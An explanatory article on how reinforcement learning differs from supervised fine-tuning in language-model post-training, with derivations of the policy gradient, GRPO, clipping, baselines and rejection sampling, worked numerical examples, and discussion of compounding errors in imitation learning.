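# Reinforcement learning on language models and how it differs from supervised fine-tuning

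## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to a language model?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is, given the words so far. In pre-training, developers fit the network to an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns the result into something people can use, such as an assistant that answers questions or an agent that writes software. Post-training mainly uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to reproduce example answers that a person or another model has written. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

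### Why a pre-trained model does not reliably answer questions

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_T)$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

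$$\pi_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ denotes its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Pre-training adjusts $\theta$ to make the training text as probable as possible, and this produces a base model.

That objective does not favour answers over other likely continuations. On the web, a question may be followed by its answer or, as on a worksheet, by more questions. The chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* in Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Goldberg (2023) points out that such continuations are valid predictions of text. A skilled user can often word the prompt so that the most likely continuation is the wanted answer, but this is awkward, and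 most people would rather ask their question directly.

The term "base model" is less precise than it was, because developers now often add worked reasoning to the later part of pre-training. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) doubts whether a true base model, with almost no ability to reason step by step, still exists.

### Supervised fine-tuning: raising the probability of a given answer

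Take a school problem: "Ana has 5 stickers and buys 2 packs of 3. How many stickers does she have now?" A base model might answer it, or might go on to a problem about Ben and his marbles. For SFT, someone supplies a demonstration, for instance "The packs hold 2 × 3 = 6 stickers. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." Many such pairs of a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ make up a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. For one pair, this is

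$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the demonstration before token $t$. The SFT loss is the average of $\ell_\theta$ over the dataset, written $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell_\theta(x,y)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. Suppose that, given the problem and the demonstration up to "2 × 3 =", the model assigns the token "6" a probability of 0.9. That token adds $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ to the loss. If the model assigned the opening word "The" a probability of 0.01, that word adds about 4.6. Lowering the total means raising the probability of the demonstration's tokens, especially those to which the model assigned low probability, whether or not they matter to the arithmetic.

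This is the same loss that developers use in pre-training, applied to different data. The main technical change is that they usually mask the prompt, so that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss and the model is no longer trained to predict the user's questions. Raschka explains that the model still processes the prompt to predict the answer, so training still shapes how the answer depends on the prompt.

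*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers in robotics and game-playing used the idea behind supervised fine-tuning long before chatbots, calling it behaviour cloning. The learner copies an expert's behaviour and receives no score for the results.

### Reinforcement learning: scoring what the model produces

RL can start from the same sticker problem without a demonstration. The model produces, say, four answers. One ends in 11, and the other three end in 21 because they add 5 and 2 before multiplying by 3. A checking program scores the correct answer 1 and the others 0. Training then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the correct one more probable, and the updated model produces new answers for the next round.

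The vocabulary comes from the older field of RL, in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in some environment. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is the number that scores it. For a single prompt $x$, training seeks the parameters with the highest expected reward:

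$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$$

With many prompts, training maximises the average of this quantity over all of them.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is the probability that the model answers correctly, which is about one in four judging by the four rollouts. The main difference from the SFT loss is that the answers in the average come from the model being trained, as $y\sim\pi_\theta$ indicates, rather than from a fixed dataset. The formula also doesn't specify any particular wording, so any rollout that arrives at 11 earns the same reward, even if it gets there through two errors that cancel out. Policy-gradient algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), are the usual way to update the parameters using these rewards.

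A rollout can also be a series of actions. In *CUA-Master* (2026), a model operates a real computer, and the reward depends on whether it completed the task. When the model only has to give a single answer, the problem is simpler than most of classical RL. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The "environment" only appends the token to the text, and the score arrives once, at the end. Classical RL agents often begin with random behaviour, whereas a language model starts with what it learned in pre-training.

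Training is on-policy when it uses text that the current model has just produced, and off-policy when the text comes from another source. RL on fresh rollouts is therefore on-policy, and SFT on demonstrations is off-policy. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two to ways of learning chess. On-policy RL is like playing games without a coach, where players get feedback on their own moves but only as a win or a loss. Imitating a stronger model is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, people who train on preferences often use "on-policy" more loosely to include text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The strict meaning applies below.

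Most descriptions of RL for language models add a second term to the objective, which holds the policy near a reference model, usually the model as it stood when RL began:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. For example, if a model can answer the sticker problem only with 11 or 21, starts at even odds, and is moved by RL to 90% for 11 and 10% for 21, its divergence from the starting model is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.04, much smaller than the gain of 0.4 in expected reward. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 0.74,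 which exceeds the gain. The order of the two distributions also matters, and swapping them in this example gives 0.51.

The penalty is there because rewards are imperfect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that a learned reward is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on, and that without a constraint the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. However, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, cite several studies in which the penalty made little difference, because the algorithm already limited the size of each update.

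### Where the reward comes from

For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. RL from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. The model produces two answers to a prompt, a person picks one, and after many thousands of these choices developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. This is typically a language model with its output layer changed so that it produces a single number. The standard assumption, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952, is that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in their scores:

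$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Once fitted, the reward model can score any number of new rollouts without human input. However, a single number leaves out much of the information in human preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that preferences have many dimensions, change with context and framing, and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

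When an answer is clearly right or wrong, a verifier can replace the reward model. For the sticker problem, the verifier is a short program that extracts the final number and compares it with 11. For code, the usual verifier runs the program against a set of tests (*DéjàQ*, 2026). RL on such scores is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the Mellum 2 developers preferred RLVR to RLHF because answers to every training prompt could be checked automatically, and they wanted to avoid the noise of a learned reward model. The two kinds of reward also measure different things. A person may well prefer an answer that explains the steps to one that says only "11", but the verifier scores them equally.

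A verifier can itself be a model. Lambert recounts in *Reward Modeling* that the researchers who built GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, trained language models to label solutions as correct or incorrect. A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, given written instructions on what to look for. Goldberg proposed something similar in 2023, when human scoring was the main bottleneck. In his proposal, a model would check whether each new answer meant the same as a human-written one. A judge can also give partial credit. For a competition problem that asks for the number of integer pairs satisfying an equation, Clay and colleagues had a model judge award points for each of five intermediate results, so a rollout could earn points even before any had reached the final answer.

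### The usual order of training stages

Developers usually pre-train a base model, often continue with a "mid-training" stage on more selective data, then apply SFT and finally RL. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* describes the roles of these stages roughly this way: pre-training supplies knowledge and fluency, SFT teaches the question-and-answer format, RLHF alters whole answers, and RLVR improves performance on questions with checkable answers.

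SFT comes first because RL can only reinforce what the model produces. If every rollout for the sticker problem continues with more questions instead of a solution, every reward is zero and RL has no successful answer to reinforce. After SFT on a few thousand worked solutions, the model will at least attempt the problem, and some attempts will succeed.

The order of training stages has become less fixed over time. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from the 2022 and 2023 recipe of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used SFT, then a reward model, then RL, to 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale RL central with its R1 model. By 2026 many developers were training several specialist models and merging their abilities into one. SFT can therefore come both before and after RL, and when a published experiment compares "SFT" with "RL",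 the RL model has often had some SFT first.

### Two senses of "reinforcement learning"

Writers disagree about what counts as RL. Goldberg includes any method that relies on an external scoring function, but acknowledges that many researchers reserve the term for a narrower family of techniques. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues use the term only for online RL, where the model keeps generating new answers as it trains.

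The difference determines how to classify some common methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, call it "RL-free", but it is RL by Goldberg's standard because it learns from judgements of sampled outputs. Another simple method samples many answers from the model, keeps those that pass a check, and runs ordinary SFT on them. Its loss is supervised, but its training data is selected based on a score.

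Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO, as commonly applied to language models, reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning on filtered answers. In their experiments, such a method performed about as well as GRPO. But their version of fine-tuning samples from the current model and uses its wrong answers as well as its right ones, so it is very different from copying a fixed set of demonstrations. Conversely, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning in which every reward is +1 and the data do not depend on the model.

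From here on, "RL" means any training driven by scores or comparisons of sampled answers, and unqualified "SFT" means training on demonstrations. We name the algorithm when a result depends on it.

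## How does a reinforcement learning update differ from a supervised one?

Both methods train a model in small steps, each of which moves the parameters a short way along a gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the objective fastest. In SFT the objective is the log-probability of the demonstrations, and in RL it is the expected reward. The two gradients nevertheless have almost the same form. Each raises or lowers the log-probability of some text, but they differ in who wrote the text and how much weight it receives.

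### Deriving the policy gradient

The SFT gradient follows directly from the loss. The demonstration $y^*$ is stored text, so the software computes its log-probability under the model and differentiates that to get $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters.

RL needs one more idea. For a single prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over every possible answer:

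$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The reward of a given answer does not depend on the parameters, since "11" solves the sticker problem whichever model writes it. Only the probabilities change when the parameters do:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible answers of just ten tokens. Sampling answers from the model does not help yet either, because the sum is not an average weighted by the model's probabilities. The log-derivative trick turns it into one. The derivative of $\log u$ is the derivative of $u$ divided by $u$, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this gives the policy gradient:

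$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is an average over the model's own answers, so a program can estimate it by sampling a few answers, scoring them and averaging the results. The estimate is called REINFORCE, after a 1992 algorithm by Ronald Williams.

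The reward enters the update only as a number that multiplies a gradient, so it can come from a source that can't be differentiated, such as a test suite or a human verdict. Training an agent likewise doesn't require differentiating through an environment that returns web pages or error messages. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the model's parameters.

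Here are the two gradients side by side, both written as directions of improvement:

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] \qquad\quad \text{RL:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert describes the multiplier as the answer to "how good was it?" and the other factor as the direction that makes the text more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, calls the multiplier a "gradient coefficient" and writes six training methods in this form, including SFT, for which the coefficient is always 1.

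### An example with three possible answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A and C are correct, and the demonstration is A. The model produces a raw score for each answer, called a logit, and converts the logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising one logit therefore raises that answer's probability and lowers the others.

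For SFT, the gradient on each logit is the target probability minus the current one, as Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. (They write it with the opposite sign, because they minimise a loss.) The target gives A all the probability, so the gradient is

$$(1, 0, 0) - (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) = (0.8, -0.5, -0.3)$$

This pushes down C even though C is correct, and nothing in the data distinguishes C from the wrong answer B. The problem is common in realistic data because, as Xie and colleagues point out, the demonstrated token is rarely the only valid way to continue.

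For RL, the same rule gives the gradient for whichever answer the model happens to sample:

| Sampled answer | Probability | Reward | Gradient of its log-probability on the logits (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | (0.8, −0.5, −0.3) |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3) |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | (−0.2, −0.5, 0.7) |

Multiplying each answer's gradient by its probability and reward, then summing the results, gives an expected RL gradient of (0.10, −0.25, 0.15), which raises both correct answers, A and C. The gradient for A is identical to the SFT gradient, so a rollout of A with a reward of 1 changes the model exactly as a demonstration of A would. The difference between the RL and SFT updates comes from the other samples, mainly the three in ten that are C.

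If each method takes one step of size 1 along its gradient, the probabilities become:

| | A | B | C | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After one SFT step | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| After one expected RL step | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The SFT step improves accuracy more than the RL step, even though it lowers the probability of C, which is also correct. Its gradient is larger because the demonstration supplies a correct answer, while RL depends on the model sampling one. Over many steps, SFT moves all the probability to A, whereas RL no longer pushes the model to change once A and C together have all the probability.

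In this example the RL gradient on each logit equals $p_k (r_k - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the expected reward. Because an answer's gradient is proportional to its current probability, C, which started ahead of A, gains more. For the same reason, the RL signal is weak when successes are rare. If the only correct answer had a probability of 0.001, the RL gradient on its logit would be about 0.001, while the SFT gradient from a demonstration of it would be 0.999.

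Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite SFT as RL on the model's own samples. The reward is 1 only for an exact copy of the demonstration, and each copy is weighted by one divided by its probability. In the example, the model samples A a fifth of the time, so the weight is 5, which restores the full SFT gradient. For a demonstration with probability 0.001, the weight would be 1,000. They blame these weights for unstable training and poor generalisation. However, the SFT gradient on a logit cannot exceed 1, so the updates are large mainly compared with RL's updates on the same answer.

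Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, which averaged 15.9% on five benchmarks before training. Plain SFT raised this average to 18.0%, and dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 31.6%. In the three-answer example, the method would shrink the gradient to (0.16, −0.10, −0.06). It would still lower C, because reweighting a demonstration does not add the information that another answer is also correct.

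### Rejection sampling: fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

The simplest way to supply that information is to let the model answer, check the answers and train on the good ones. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score them and keep only those with the highest reward, which usually means the correct ones.
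3. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers with the ordinary SFT loss.

The method also works with a learned reward model as the filter. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers used it that way for several early assistants, including OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

Rejection sampling with a right-or-wrong filter gives the same gradient, up to a scale factor, as the policy gradient with rewards of 0 and 1. A reward of 0 removes a wrong answer from the average, just as the filter does, and a reward of 1 leaves the SFT gradient of a correct answer unchanged. In the three-answer example, the filter keeps A and C in the ratio 2 to 3, so the training distribution is (0.4, 0, 0.6). Subtracting the model's current probabilities gives a gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). This is twice the RL gradient because the average covers only the half of the samples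 that passed, so halving the step size would make the two updates equal.

Filtering also changes the distribution as little as possible while leaving only correct answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves this, measuring the change by KL divergence from the distribution that produced the samples. Here the divergence is 0.69, compared with 1.61 for a model that always answers A.

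The match with the policy gradient is exact only if the samples come from the current model. If developers instead sample once, filter, and train on the result for many steps, the data gradually go out of date. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two versions on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They performed similarly early in training, when the model had barely changed, but the version that kept drawing new samples later took a clear lead.

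### Baselines and advantages

REINFORCE estimates can be very noisy, since each one depends on a handful of samples. The standard remedy is to subtract a number $b$, called a baseline, from every reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

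The proof requires that $b$ not depend on the sampled answer, though it may depend on the prompt.

The baseline does change how much individual estimates vary. In the three-answer example, the gradient on A's logit averages 0.10, and its variance is 0.13 with raw rewards and one sample at a time. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.5 cuts the variance to 0.03. The benefit is greater when all rewards are high. If a verifier gave 11 points for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one, the expected gradient would be the same, but the variance without a baseline would be about 19, because each update would strongly raise the probability of the sampled answer, right or wrong. A baseline of 10.5 brings the variance back to 0.03.

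An advantage is a reward minus the policy's average reward on the same prompt, so it measures how much better an answer did than the model usually does. In the example, correct answers have an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5, so a rollout of B now lowers B's probability instead of having no effect. Learning from wrong answers doesn't necessarily give RL a different objective from rejection sampling. With fresh samples, the two methods have the same expected gradient direction on each prompt, but they differ in what they learn from a limited number of rollouts.

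The policy's true average reward is unknown, so algorithms estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network, called a value network, to predict the reward from the text so far. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* notes that it is also hard to train accurately for every token when the score comes only at the end.

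### GRPO step by step

GRPO needs no value network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. One round goes as follows:

1. The current policy produces a group of $G$ answers to a prompt.
2. A verifier or reward model gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

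$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

4. Every token in answer $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$.
5. The parameters move to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, within limits set by clipping.
6. The updated policy produces new answers.

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. The two larger positive advantages balance the six smaller negative ones, so the total is zero. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. If all eight were correct, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update beyond the KL penalty.

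The first GRPO experiments used 64 answers per question and a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$. GRPO subtracts that penalty from the objective, whereas the usual PPO recipe for language models subtracts it from the reward.

The group mean does not strictly satisfy the condition for a baseline, because it includes the reward of the answer it is compared with. The mean reward of the other answers would satisfy it. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that using the group mean instead does no harm, because it only multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$. For 8 rollouts this factor is 7/8, which a slightly larger step size would offset. The result applies before the division by the standard deviation.

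Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable. The standard deviation is largest when a group splits evenly between right and wrong answers, so the division gives relatively more weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* compares GRPO with two popular variants, Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, and DAPO, which discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the division had little effect, and most of GRPO's lead over plain REINFORCE came from ignoring prompts on which every answer was wrong. Their REINFORCE had no baseline and gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so it kept lowering the probability of every answer to those prompts.

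### Clipping: reusing rollouts without moving too far

Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. Algorithms correct for this with the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

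Multiplying the advantage by this ratio, a technique called importance sampling, makes up for the fact that the current policy would choose the token more or less often. By itself, however, it does not stop the policy from moving very far on the evidence of one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore introduced clipping, which GRPO took over from PPO. For each token, the algorithm maximises

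$$\min\left(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens of each answer and then over the group.

Clipping stops a token's update only when the policy has already moved far enough in the intended direction. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token in a correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, a rise in its probability from 0.10 to 0.13 gives a ratio of 1.3. The unclipped term is then 2.25 and the clipped one is 2.08, so the minimum is 2.08. That value stays the same if the probability rises further, so its gradient is zero and this batch stops pushing the token's probability up. In a wrong answer, the push down stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. But if the probability of a token in a wrong answer has risen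 by 30%, the minimum is the unclipped term, and training can still lower the probability.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robots, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because training on one robot ended far worse than random behaviour. Those policies were tiny networks, but Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied rejection sampling to a 7-billion-parameter language model. The plain version averaged 52.3% on three mathematics benchmarks. Adding both the ratio and clipping raised this to 56.1%, close to GRPO's 56.3%. Adding the ratio without clipping gave a lower score than the plain version.

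On the first step after sampling, every ratio should be exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and the update is the ordinary policy gradient. In practice the ratios are only approximately 1. Han and Hu explain that large training systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and that the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. RL on "fresh" rollouts is therefore slightly off-policy. Correcting whole answers means multiplying the ratios of all their tokens, which compounds small errors. A discrepancy of 1% per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Correcting each token separately, as GRPO does, avoids these extreme values, but it corrects only for the choice of each token and not for how often the current policy would have reached that point in the text.

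### One score for thousands of tokens

SFT gives every token of a demonstration its own target, whereas RL with a single final reward has to divide one score among all the tokens that led to it. This is called the credit assignment problem. GRPO handles it crudely, giving every token in an answer the same advantage. If a rollout for the sticker problem correctly finds that the packs hold 6 stickers but then adds 5 and 6 to get 12, training makes the correct multiplication less likely along with the faulty addition.

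Comparing several rollouts corrects part of this error. If all eight rollouts have the same length and begin with the same words, the updates to those words cancel because the advantages add up to zero. If the correct multiplication appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its total weight is $1.73 + 1.73 - 0.58 \approx +2.9$, so it still becomes more likely. The correction works less well for long answers, where most passages occur in only one rollout and no other rollout can offset an undeserved score.

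Answers have become much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical solution to a grade-school problem at about 500 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-R1 averages around 23,000 on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Agents often use between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens over dozens of turns. If such an agent fails a task because of one bad tool call on its third turn, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

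A finer method estimates the advantage of each step, or how much it changed the chance of success. One way to do this is to stop a rollout at some point and let the model finish it many times from there. If the model solves the sticker problem in 25% of attempts from the start but in 90% once it has written "2 × 3 = 6", that step has an advantage of +0.65. The extra sampling takes a lot of compute, and it is also difficult to do properly for agents because, as Zhang stresses, feeding the same text back to the model does not restore the files or web pages as they were at that point.

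Another option is to train a reward model that scores each step of a solution. GRPO with step-by-step scores beat GRPO with a single score per answer in *DeepSeekMath*'s tests. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token. Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 for assigning credit in language-model RL, but the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists credit assignment as an active research topic for reasoning models.

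### Placing the methods in a grid

The main training methods differ in whether the model trains on its own text and whether training lowers the probability of any answers. Shenfeld and colleagues designed an experiment with one method for each of the four combinations. Their offline preference method was SimPO, a relative of DPO.

| | Only good answers | Good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's own text** | Rejection sampling with fresh samples | GRPO, PPO |
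| **Text from another source** | SFT on demonstrations | Offline preference methods, such as DPO and SimPO on a fixed set of pairs |

Some methods belong in different cells depending on how developers collect the data. Rejection sampling moves towards the bottom row if the samples come from an old version of the model. DPO moves to the top row if developers keep generating new pairs with the current model. Only methods in the bottom-left cell train on neither the model's own answers nor examples of what to avoid.

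## Why might demonstrations not be enough?

In the three-answer example, one step of SFT raised accuracy more than one step of RL because the demonstration supplied a correct answer. To justify using RL, we therefore need to identify something that copying correct answers does not provide.

### Compounding errors

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the demonstration. When it answers a real question, it predicts from text it has written. If it writes "2 × 3 = 5" in the sticker problem, it has to continue from a line that appears in no demonstration, which makes another mistake more likely.

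Roboticists met this problem first. A car that has learned to steer by copying a good driver may drift towards the edge of the road, where the good driver never went. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a bound on the damage that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell had derived earlier. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each step carries a penalty of at most 1, and the learner departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the clipping range.) The learner's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the chance of at least one slip is about 10%, and if a slip could spoil all 100 steps, the expected extra penalty would be about $0.1 \times 100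 = 10$.

That is the worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite the problem of predicting a yes-or-no sequence in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip reverses it. With the same numbers, the formula for this problem gives 4.7 mistakes. For a sequence ten times as long, at 1,000 steps, it gives 284, about 60 times as many.

In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts and an expert says what to do in each situation the learner reaches. DAgger adds those corrections to the dataset, retrains the learner and repeats. The bound becomes $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u = 1$, the example gives 0.1 extra mistakes instead of 10. If a single error can ruin the whole task,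 $u$ can be as large as 100 and the advantage disappears. RL also trains the learner in situations it reaches itself, but with a score instead of an expert's correction.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of this problem, which for years looked like a basic weakness of imitation, came from how earlier theorists analysed it. The older analysis counts disagreements with the expert step by step. The SFT loss, summed over a demonstration, is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, so a learner that fits it well is unlikely to depart from the expert anywhere in the answer. If the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps is 0.001, the expected damage is at most $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$, the same as for interactive learning.

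More exactly, they show that with $n$ demonstrations the shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. When every step earns reward, $R$ grows with $T$, and so the shortfall grows linearly rather than quadratically. When only the final answer earns a score, $R$ is fixed and length does not enter the bound at all.

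The result requires that one set of parameters serve all steps, as it does in a language model. The learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, which is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one, and the expert must be deterministic. For experts who vary their behaviour, as human writers do, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case if every step earns reward, though it becomes linear when mistakes are recoverable. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Small tests on language generation gave similar but less clear results. Foster and colleagues still expect imitation to be unstable in some practical settings and consider existing theory too coarse to explain when.

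It is also unclear how far the robotics argument carries over to text. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that learning to recover from mistakes is of little obvious use to a model that can add tokens but not delete them. A model that reasons at length before answering can write a correction further on, so practice on its own mistakes could matter a good deal. Short answers leave much less room for correction.

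### Goldberg's three arguments

In a 2023 essay, Goldberg asked why chatbot developers used RL when SFT is much easier. Goldberg considered three answers and found some much more convincing than others.

One argument is that SFT penalises every wording except the demonstrator's, even though a question usually has many valid answers. In the three-answer example, SFT penalised the correct answer C. Goldberg found the argument intuitive but was "still not convinced" that it matters much, because SFT works well in practice.

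Goldberg gives more weight to the argument from negative feedback and accepts it as part of the reason for RL. Demonstrations show only what to do. In formal learning theory, a careless or hostile teacher can mislead a learner that relies on them by withholding important examples. A learner that can propose its own answers and be told when they are wrong is much harder to mislead, provided the teacher answers truthfully. The next section covers how training uses wrong answers.

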